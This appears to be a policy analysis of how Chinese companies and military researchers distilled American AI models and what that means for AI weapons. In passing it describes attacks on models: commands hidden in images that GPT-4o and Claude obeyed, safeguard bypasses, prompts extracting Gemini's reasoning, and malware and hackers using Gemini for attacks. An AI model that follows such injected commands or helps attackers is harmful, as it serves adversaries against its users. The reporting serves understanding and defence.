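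MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total, and sought Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million and sought a wider range of skills, including reasoning, data analysis, operating a computer and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, or less than one percent.

DeepSeek may have gained more from its queries than one would expect from their number. In some, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. In others, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces training data much like a reasoning trace. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives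 to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects.

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month or two. A single account would often have looked normal, so Anthropic had to look for similar prompts arriving across many accounts at the same time. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with ordinary customers' requests.

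Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's collection while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which strongly suggests that the collection was deliberate.

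Anthropic competes with these companies and used the post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Those interests give little reason to doubt its counts. But query logs can't establish its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Only the Chinese companies could run the two-team test that would settle it. Anthropic also warned that foreign laboratories could pass copied abilities to armed forces and intelligence services, but it gave no example.

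Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). The memo, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, and that accounts linked to them had reached the models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. But in July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

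Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to reason in the user's own language, and Google inferred that whoever sent them wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google caught the campaign while it was under way. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and saw no direct attacks on its models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. A military threat model that lists only Chinese AI companies as adversaries would miss some of these copiers.

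### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about foreign distillation. He accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" but named no company, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). He conceded that models made this way do not match the original's full performance, although they can appear to do so on selected benchmarks and cost far less. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also quotes his warning that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

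The administration had a reason to stress these faults, since the State Department was telling its diplomats to warn other governments about the risks of using models distilled from American ones (Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*). Still, the concession agrees with the distillation experiments, in which small student models fell far short of their teachers on hard problems. The faults also matter more in a weapon, because a drone that recognises tanks only in benchmark pictures is useless, whereas a customer can tolerate a chatbot that does well on benchmarks and makes mistakes elsewhere.

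The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued the advisory of 8 September, which is numbered AA26-251A according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and listed the American models each had queried. The details below come from accounts of the advisory in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

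| Company | When | American models queried | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Legal work, tool use, step-by-step reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering, mathematics, computer vision |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents for its Qwen models |
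| MiniMax | No date given | Claude Code, other Claude models, Gemini | Reasoning traces and reinforcement-learning data |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Reasoning, coding and agents for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies estimated the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that they also called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. None of the abilities in the table is specifically military, though armed forces can use good coding and reasoning. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies describing the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

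Some of the advisory's evidence overlaps with Anthropic's. Both describe MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and the agencies cite industry reports of networks with tens of thousands of accounts. The advisory therefore isn't a fully independent check on the companies' evidence. It does extend that evidence, especially to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, though Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June.

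The dates for DeepSeek are also puzzling. SecureWorld reports that the agencies linked the campaign to the training of two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, and listed GPT-5 among the teacher models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, but GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But a campaign that began in late 2024 would have had only weeks to contribute to the first V3. The agencies did write "at least" late 2024, so the campaign may have begun earlier.

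The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented this as an inference and offered no direct evidence of state direction. The findings therefore support a threat statement in which the adversary is a commercially motivated company that may or may not have a military customer.

The advisory's timing was also political. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) notes that it came weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and President Xi, and after the Treasury secretary raised the prospect of sanctions. The agencies also advised developers to detect copying, share intelligence and alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

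### The denials, and a test by Chinese researchers

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations each time. In April its embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes an embassy statement that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, Deccan Chronicle quoted embassy spokesman Liu Chang calling the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. These replies don't address any particular account, query or model.

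None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited its own innovations. DeepSeek has offered the most specific denial. According to Dawn, it said earlier that it had trained V3 on naturally occurring data gathered by web crawling and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI.

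A company can train a model on ChatGPT's outputs unintentionally, because people post a great deal of its text online and a web crawler will collect some of it. This makes the best evidence from outside American companies and agencies harder to interpret. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the safeguards of several Chinese models and asked about their origins. The output from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, and the output from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The test is good evidence that outputs from American models reached the training data, but it can't show whether a company bought millions of answers or collected other people's chats from the web.

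Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a fuller case for the Chinese side. It accuses Washington of a double standard, since Stanford and Berkeley researchers used GPT outputs to help build the models Alpaca and Vicuna. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that academics commonly distil commercial models, and that the field largely accepts this if they don't build competing products. The Fudan article also cites Cursor, an American company that built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That is a poor comparison because Moonshot had published the weights, so Cursor didn't need to collect any outputs.

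The article is more persuasive on what distillation can't transfer. DeepSeek is known for network designs that process long texts with less computation, and a developer can't work out such a design from a model's answers. So distillation may explain part of what the Chinese models can do, but hardly their efficiency. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it is relevant to whether copying is wrong, not to whether it took place.

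### The military papers

The most direct evidence on military use comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which Military Times carried in July 2026. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

| Institution | Teacher | Task | Stage reached |
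|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) | GPT-3.5 | Describing computer code in one sentence | Experiment, meant for military networks |
| North University of China, with ties to the arms industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Sorting social-media text | Experiment, with monitoring and moderation as proposed uses |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | InstructGPT | Step-by-step reasoning | Experiment |
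| National University of Defense Technology | None named | Analysing a drone's video for navigation and targeting | Small model designed for drones |
| Academy of Military Sciences | None named | Recognising targets at sea | Simulated operation with tactical hardware |
| Air Force Engineering University and two PLA partners | Several, none named as American | Building a substitute model in order to attack it | Experiment |
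| A smart-city institute of China Electronics Technology Group | Apparently Chinese models | Identifying faces in crowds | Small model designed for street cameras |

The teacher models in the first three rows are American, and none of the three projects is about a weapon. A tool that describes code helps programmers maintain software. One that sorts social-media posts helps officials watch or censor the public, which is a serious harm but doesn't involve building weapons. The Xidian team collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's model and corrected the weaker ones by hand, so its student model also learned from human corrections. Cheung quotes the team's claim that the method greatly improved performance.

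The drone and naval papers are much closer to weapons, but the reports name no American teacher model for either. Reuters describes the drone researchers as shrinking an image-processing model, which is the ordinary use of distillation, and the naval researchers probably did the same. The published evidence doesn't support the conclusion that American chatbots taught Chinese drones to find targets, though someone who reads about all these papers in one article could easily draw it. The evidence doesn't rule it out either, since the reports may omit the teacher. No published case matches the invented threat statement about a strike drone.

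Two other papers are about attacking models. The Air Force Engineering University team distilled several teacher models into a substitute, then built tools to attack it. Defenders worry about this kind of offline search for weaknesses. Cheung reads the work as preparation for copying closed models, but the paper's title and description fit the simpler aim of fooling those models at least as well. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. An enemy could use this trick against a decision-support system that accepts photographs, but would gain no new ability of its own.

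### The code-summary paper, checked against its model

The GPT-3.5 case is the clearest example of a Chinese military unit training a model on an American model's outputs. Military Times reports that Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, but the abstract of the unit's paper doesn't mention military code. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that many organisations can't send their code to an outside company. According to the abstract, the researchers trained an open-source model with 350 million weights on example outputs from GPT-3.5, so that programmers could summarise code without GPT-3.5.

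Reuters' wording is also hard to reconcile with its own report that the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. A unit with that worry is unlikely to have sent its secret code to OpenAI. More likely, it trained the student model on harmless code and planned to run it on sensitive code.

The experiment also closely resembles an American one. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) did the same work at the University of Notre Dame with the same teacher and a student of the same size. The Chinese abstract follows theirs almost sentence for sentence. Cheung quotes the unit's finding of no significant difference between teacher and student in accuracy, completeness or concision, which is the same result Su and McMillan had reported.

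Su and McMillan collected 2.15 million summaries of open-source Java code from GPT-3.5 and published them. The Chinese unit could therefore have trained its model on these summaries without querying OpenAI itself. It is unknown whether the unit did this, but if so, closing its accounts would not have prevented the training.

The Notre Dame study also includes a comparison close to the two-team test, in which GPT-3.5's outputs helped modestly. Su and McMillan trained one model on about 170,000 summaries by GPT-3.5 and another on the same number by human programmers. Reviewers preferred the GPT-trained model's summaries in 71 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 24 percent. Their accuracy ratings averaged 2.99 and 2.86 on a four-point scale, too small a difference to show that either model was more accurate.

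Trained on all 2.15 million summaries, the student came close to its teacher. Reviewers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries in 52 percent of comparisons and the student's in 46 percent. Training took ten and a half hours on one workstation graphics card. This is about as easy as distillation gets, since the task is narrow, each answer is one sentence and the code is free. For the same task, a military programmer could now use any good open-weight model as the teacher, or skip the training and run that model directly, so GPT-3.5's outputs probably add almost nothing today.

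Chinese military researchers have previously started from a capable American model's weights, a more direct route than collecting its outputs. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model for answering questions about military intelligence from public sources. The team, which included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, built it by tuning Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records gathered online. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B on four measures that compare a model's words with a reference answer, but such measures show little about whether an intelligence judgement is right.

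### How much weight the papers can bear

Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after it is done. The papers therefore describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024, and Cheung reasonably calls them a floor for current Chinese abilities. They don't show how far current work exceeds that floor. An army that had put a model trained on an American model's outputs into a missile would also be unlikely to describe it in a journal, so the absence of a weapon from these papers is only weak evidence that none exists.

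Some of the identifications are uncertain. Reuters calls Unit 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because unit numbers beginning with 96 belong to that service. The paper gives only the number and a Beijing address. A missile force and a cyber unit would summarise code for different purposes, so neither description is a sound basis for inferring the unit's aims.

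Three of Cheung's notes also appear to be mixed up. The passage on hidden commands in pictures of tanks cites a paper about removing watermarks, the passage on watermarks cites one about classifying text, and the passage on the Claude classifier cites one about hidden commands in military command systems. This looks like a clerical error and doesn't undermine the cases themselves.

Two of Cheung's other citations don't match the claims they are meant to support. Cheung says researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China are trying to avoid detection in distillation attacks. Judging by its title, their paper is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, where many computers train a shared model together. Cheung's own note says they used distillation to make a tampered model look normal to the system's defences, which isn't evidence that anyone is hiding queries to Claude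 or ChatGPT. Cheung also credits another institute of China Electronics Technology Group with building tools for intelligence collection and malware detection, but the cited paper is a survey of the field.

In Military Times, Cheung described a systematic effort to capture Western models' reasoning steps for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. The individual cases support a narrower claim. The student model for code summaries learned from single sentences that contained no reasoning, and the Xidian team collected reasoning, but on general problems. In the written conclusion, Cheung is more measured and describes distillation's role in Chinese AI as problematic but not decisive. That assessment carries some weight because Cheung wants the practice curbed.

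### Attack software that queries Gemini

The only weapons in the record are cyber weapons, and nobody had to copy a model to make them. In September 2025 Google's analysts found malware, which they named HONESTCUE, that sends a request to Gemini, receives program code in reply and runs it to fetch more malware. By a strict reading, this is a small AI-enabled weapon, because a commercial model's output is a working part of the attack. Google suspects that the developer is one person or a small group of modest skill who was still testing the idea, and has not linked the malware to any known group.

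State-backed hackers use the answers more simply, as advice. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT31, a group based in China, posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse weaknesses and plan tests against particular American targets. Another China-based group consulted Gemini several days a week, mainly to fix its code, and tried to build an AI tool for auditing software. Google disabled the accounts and said it had not seen any such group gain a breakthrough ability.

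These cases need their own threat statement. The hackers did not train a student model or need a large budget, because a single good answer could be useful the same day. But they depended on continued access. If Google blocks the account that HONESTCUE uses, the software loses the function that Gemini supplied. Blocking an account would not disable a distilled copy running on somebody else's computer.

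### The Chinese army's worry about its own models

Chinese military researchers also treat their own models' outputs as a security risk. According to Military Times, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper in January 2026 on data-free distillation, which means copying a model from its answers without its training data. The team proposed defences that would mask the logical information hidden in a model's public outputs.

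The paper is evidence that these researchers consider Chinese models worth copying and take the risk seriously, but not that anyone has copied one. In a survey that Cheung describes, researchers at the same university proposed distilling knowledge of how to break commercial models' safeguards into small, fast tools that could attack those models continuously.

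## From a copied ability to a working weapon

Suppose the company in the invented threat statement trains a model on a public product's answers, and the model identifies 84 percent of the armoured vehicles in 2,000 photographs. Its customer, the armed forces of a rival state, wanted a drone that finds and strikes such vehicles. The company still has no airframe or munition, and it does not know how the model performs in rain.

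### The stages of a weapons programme

The remaining work has seven stages. Another model's outputs help most with adaptation, somewhat with data and code, and little with the rest.

| Stage | What another model's outputs can supply | What the military must get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | Labels for pictures it already has | Recordings from its own cameras, radars and sonars |
| Adaptation | Worked examples, reasoning traces, code | A base model, computing time, experienced engineers |
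| Computing hardware | Advice | Chips that fit the weapon's size and power supply |
| Integration | Code that connects programs | Access to the airframe, radios or command network |
| Testing | Ideas for test cases, a first round of grading | Ranges, realistic targets, jamming, flight time |
| Production | Help with planning and paperwork | Factories, parts, munitions |
| Trained users | Manuals and exercises | Practice, and officers who know when to overrule the system |

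The data a weapon needs can be very different from anything a commercial model was trained on. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines by their sound and to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. To notice a submarine, a navy must know what the sea sounds like without one, so the PLA also sought projects to record underwater noise, salinity and temperature. Someone trying to copy a chatbot's abilities can't get such recordings by questioning it.

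A model's outputs help most with adaptation, but mainly at the start. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that developers first train a language model on about a million prompts paired with good answers, which a stronger model can write. They then generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that good prompts are now often harder to obtain than good answers. For a military tool, the prompts would be realistic staff problems, which the armed forces have but a foreign chatbot mostly lacks.

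Distillation can reduce the computing needed for training, but a military still needs chips to run the finished model. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, researchers at a PLA artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. The same article describes DeepSeek's V3 as more compact and better suited to them. This is puzzling because the full versions of both models have 671 billion weights, too many for a small drone. Military Times reports that Chinese governments subsidise work on shrinking models for drones and satellites. However, a developer can shrink its own model without using outputs from anyone else's.

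Integration is harder to judge from outside. In one tender, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. In others, it sought ways to move data between networks. A good coding model could write much of the software, but engineers would still have to learn how each radio and sensor behaves and keep the links working while an enemy jams them.

A copied ability is most likely to disappoint in testing. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese defence institutes that evaluated DeepSeek models found fluctuating delays and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Some of the tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. A military that distilled its model from another would also have to check for inherited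 faults.

Saving time at one stage doesn't always make the weapon ready sooner. Suppose the company needs six months for the recogniser and 15 for the airframe and flight trials, and works on both at once. If the public product's answers cut the recogniser's time to four months, the drone still takes 15 months. The outputs speed up the programme only if the recogniser would otherwise be the last part finished.

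Several stages take less work when the weapon is software. A decision-support system can run in a data centre and doesn't have to be manufactured by the thousand. The difficult stages are getting data, integrating the system and training its users. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But the officers who most need the advice are probably the least able to notice when it is wrong, and no model's outputs can solve that problem.

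Cyber weapons skip even more stages. The attacker can produce one by copying a file, and needs a realistic copy of the target's network, rather than a firing range, to test it. The attacker also needs a way into the target and people who can exploit it, though AI agents increasingly do part of that work.

### Two routes from outputs to armed forces

In the direct route, a military unit or weapons bureau trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model. It can choose questions that target a particular skill, but if it queries the rival's model itself, a foreign company's logs will contain a record of its interests. None of the published Chinese cases that name an American model as the source of training outputs is about a weapon.

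In the indirect route, a commercial company collects the outputs to improve a general-purpose model, and the military then buys or downloads that model. The company may have no military purpose, and the military may not know or care where the model's abilities came from. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that abilities taken from American models can reach the PLA this way through military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The article advocates sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given campaign adds to a model.

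The indirect route contributes to an AI weapon only if the outputs noticeably improved the company's model, the military uses that model, and the model gives a weapon a useful capability that the military could not have obtained as easily elsewhere. Procurement records provide good evidence that the PLA wants these companies' models, but much less evidence that it has fielded them in weapons, and almost none about what the American outputs contributed.

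### What the Chinese tenders show

The 9,000 tenders in the CSET study are less alarming than their number suggests. The study counted virtual reality equipment, data collection and smart manufacturing as AI-related, and it found no request for a major weapons system. Many of the tenders had small budgets, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests they were for prototypes. A tender also describes what a buyer hopes to get, and the study could not establish which projects produced something the PLA adopted.

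The study also includes no classified tenders. It largely leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which are to be covered separately, so the absence of strike drones means little. The tenders are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check the examples.

Most of the targeting tenders were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA repeatedly asked for software to combine data from different sensors. If it had mainly lacked a capable general-purpose model, it would probably have made more requests for such models and fewer for ways to clean up a sonar signal. But this period ended just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so later tenders are a better test of the indirect route.

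*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another tender was for DeepSeek in a command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for its use in propaganda and "psychological attack". The command system would be part of an AI-enabled weapon if the PLA built it and armed the vehicles.

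These tenders make up a tiny share of Chinese military purchasing. Jamestown Foundation found dozens that named DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Counts may also be too high because the same project can appear twice. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attacks, with DeepSeek supporting "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports a notice dated 10 July with the same two phrases. The notices may be for separate projects, or the PLA may have advertised one project twice.

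The second notice comes from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees also found a 2024 tender to run models from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, on a military office network, and a 2026 tender for command-system servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. According to IANS, people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

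The PLA doesn't have to pay for most of these models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' code and weights. The tenders are mainly for the work and equipment needed to make a model useful. A private company in Shanxi, among the biggest winners the Jamestown Foundation identified, holds defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, all for AI hardware. Its computing equipment uses mainly Huawei chips. Most of the spending therefore goes to stages where a foreign model's outputs are of little help.

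The P60, a vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, is the closest example to a finished machine. IBTimes UK's *From Drone Swarms to Robot Dogs* describes it as performing combat-support tasks at up to 50 kilometres an hour with DeepSeek's technology. By that description, the technology could do anything from steering the vehicle to answering an operator's questions. The article draws on Reuters' review of Chinese papers, patents and tenders, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products in these records had been built.

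None of this establishes what American outputs contributed. McFaul and Bresnick write that DeepSeek's models were "reportedly distilled" from American ones, but don't pursue the subject because their argument is about chips. One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate a model's origins. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, to model how objects appear in infrared and at other wavelengths. It planned to use Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The second name probably refers to a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. If so, much of the American contribution came from weights that Meta had published, whatever R1 itself gained from American outputs.

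### Elbaum's argument

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) presents the strongest version of the worry. It argues that the Pentagon builds its most advanced systems on commercial frontier models, and that a rival can distil those models and erase the American advantage before the Pentagon has finished building on them. Firewalls protect the copies on classified networks, but anyone with a subscription can query the public versions. Elbaum bases proposals for protecting the American lead on this argument.

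Elbaum concedes two points that limit the conclusion. A military advantage requires access to a frontier model, but the armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy it. It would also be hard to work out how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Elbaum still thinks distillation very likely accounts for a significant part, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has about 15 percent.

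The point about timing holds for models but is overstated for weapons. If the Pentagon needs a year to turn a frontier model into a working system, a rival that distils the same model must do the same work on its own networks, with its own data. Copying the model would erase the American advantage only if the rival did that work faster, which is possible. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in models doesn't guarantee that its armed forces will outdo the PLA in deploying AI. But guarding outputs would do little to speed up American deployment.

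Some of Elbaum's evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, but Arena ranks models by which answers its users prefer, which has little to do with how well a model can track a ship. Elbaum also describes a 2023 Stanford model as a distilled copy of Meta's Llama, made for $600 when Llama cost $82,000. The Stanford team started with Llama's published weights and trained them further on answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 paid only for that further training, and the team would still have needed the $82,000 to build the base model from scratch.

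### What Elbaum's critics say

Some critics hold that a student inherits only part of its teacher's ability. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Military Times that distillation transfers "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system". His company has an interest in the view that copying can't replace good data, but the distillation experiments also support that view. This limit is less reassuring for weapons than for chatbots. A strike drone needs to recognise vehicles but doesn't need to write legal opinions, so a few selected abilities may be enough if the teacher has the ones the drone needs.

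Others question how much distillation contributes even to general models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the major gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese experts could write the starting data instead, though this would be slower and more expensive. Beren's company, Zyphra, distils models, so Beren has inside knowledge but also a stake in the question. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, but thinks it still helps when a model moves into a field where American laboratories are far ahead. Military planning could be such a field, if a company had trained a model for it and let the public query it.

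This weakens the argument based on China's shortage of computing power. If most of the improvement comes after training on the distilled data, Chinese companies still need a lot of computing power to reach the frontier. Their military customers seem to be short of it too. Ta Nea's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek account of the US-China Commission's annual report, describes the PLA as seeking Nvidia processors for AI weapons because the Chinese alternatives are inferior.

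### Open-weight models as the alternative

The most important objection is that a rival can often download a model instead of copying one through its outputs. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to Luong. American companies also publish weights, and CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026) links to an account of US military and contractor interest in OpenAI's open-weight models. A rival can also use an open-weight model as the teacher for distillation. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often smaller and less obvious than the leading model, and that open models may be easier to distil from.

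In cyber operations, the free alternative is already very good. The House Homeland Security Committee report cites a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Because Zhipu published the weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. Zhipu almost certainly matched Mythos Preview without copying it, since Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which would have kept Zhipu from collecting the model's answers in bulk. Distilling weaker American models may have helped Zhipu start.

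Both sides tend to overlook that most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American ones. An army that can download Qwen may gain almost nothing from querying ChatGPT. But if earlier distillation made Qwen much better, American outputs have already helped that army and everyone else who downloads the model. That earlier help could be why new outputs add so little. Elbaum's argument is stronger as a claim about this cumulative effect than as a claim about any one rival.

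The same distinction explains an apparent disagreement about how to judge Chinese models. The CNAS (2026) report, from a Washington think tank, recommends judging them by what they can do instead of how far they trail American models, and concludes that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Judging models by their capabilities is the right way to estimate the total danger, but it doesn't measure how much an exposed output adds to it.

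The free supply may also shrink. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or military targets. If these restrictions last, the Chinese models that foreign armies and hackers can get will fall behind the best ones, and other models' outputs will become more valuable to them. The PLA would probably keep its access. Weights already downloaded will stay available to everyone.

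### Khlaaf and colleagues on controls

If rivals can copy or download useful models, it is unclear how much controls on weights and computing power help. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that these controls do very little, because a threshold for training computation misses small models built for one military task, which can outperform large general models at that task. They would restrict data instead, especially the personal information in commercial models.

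They are right about thresholds. A recogniser small enough to run on a drone takes far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so a reporting rule set at that level would not cover it. But this doesn't show that limits on computing power are futile, as they go on to claim. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA tenders from 2023 to 2026 for American-designed AI hardware, including export-controlled chips. These repeated requests suggest that the hardware matters to the PLA, so controls on chips may slow a programme even though a threshold can't identify the dangerous models.

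Their conclusion against guarding weights is partly correct, but their argument for it is doubtful. They write that adversaries can extract a model's parameters from its predictions, but researchers have recovered only the last layer of large language models this way. A better argument is that rivals can use good open-weight models even if a company guards its own weights. Guarding them still denies rivals the best model, including abilities that nobody has thought to query.

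The argument about personal data matters most for decision support. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that models trained on web pages and data brokers' records could connect people's private lives to automated target lists, and that no known method reliably removes such data afterwards. They cite research in which an attempt to delete a person's record from a model let an attacker reconstruct it. The danger to these people is real, but a model's memory is a poor source of data for building a weapon. A targeting staff needs to know where somebody is today, and a language model produces fragments that may be years old or invented. Data brokers or a hacked phone company would supply better records.

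One of their own examples supports this. Someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service, which found web pages about a stranger, and a language model then worked out the person's name and job from those pages. Because the search service supplied the identity, an adversary could do this with any competent model, even one trained on no personal data, so cleaning up the training data would not prevent it.

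If data is what sets military AI systems apart, as their paper emphasises, then a rival that collects outputs but has no suitable sensors lacks the most important part. This makes observed outputs less worrying for recognition weapons than their paper implies, except where the outputs include labelled military images.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

An army could run the two-team test on staff-planning problems. Both teams would start from the same open-weight model, but only one would train on a frontier model's answers. If that team's system planned much better, Elbaum's concern would apply at least to decision support. The teams should also try to connect their models to a realistic command network. If the gain disappeared at that stage, the result would support the view that integration is the bottleneck.

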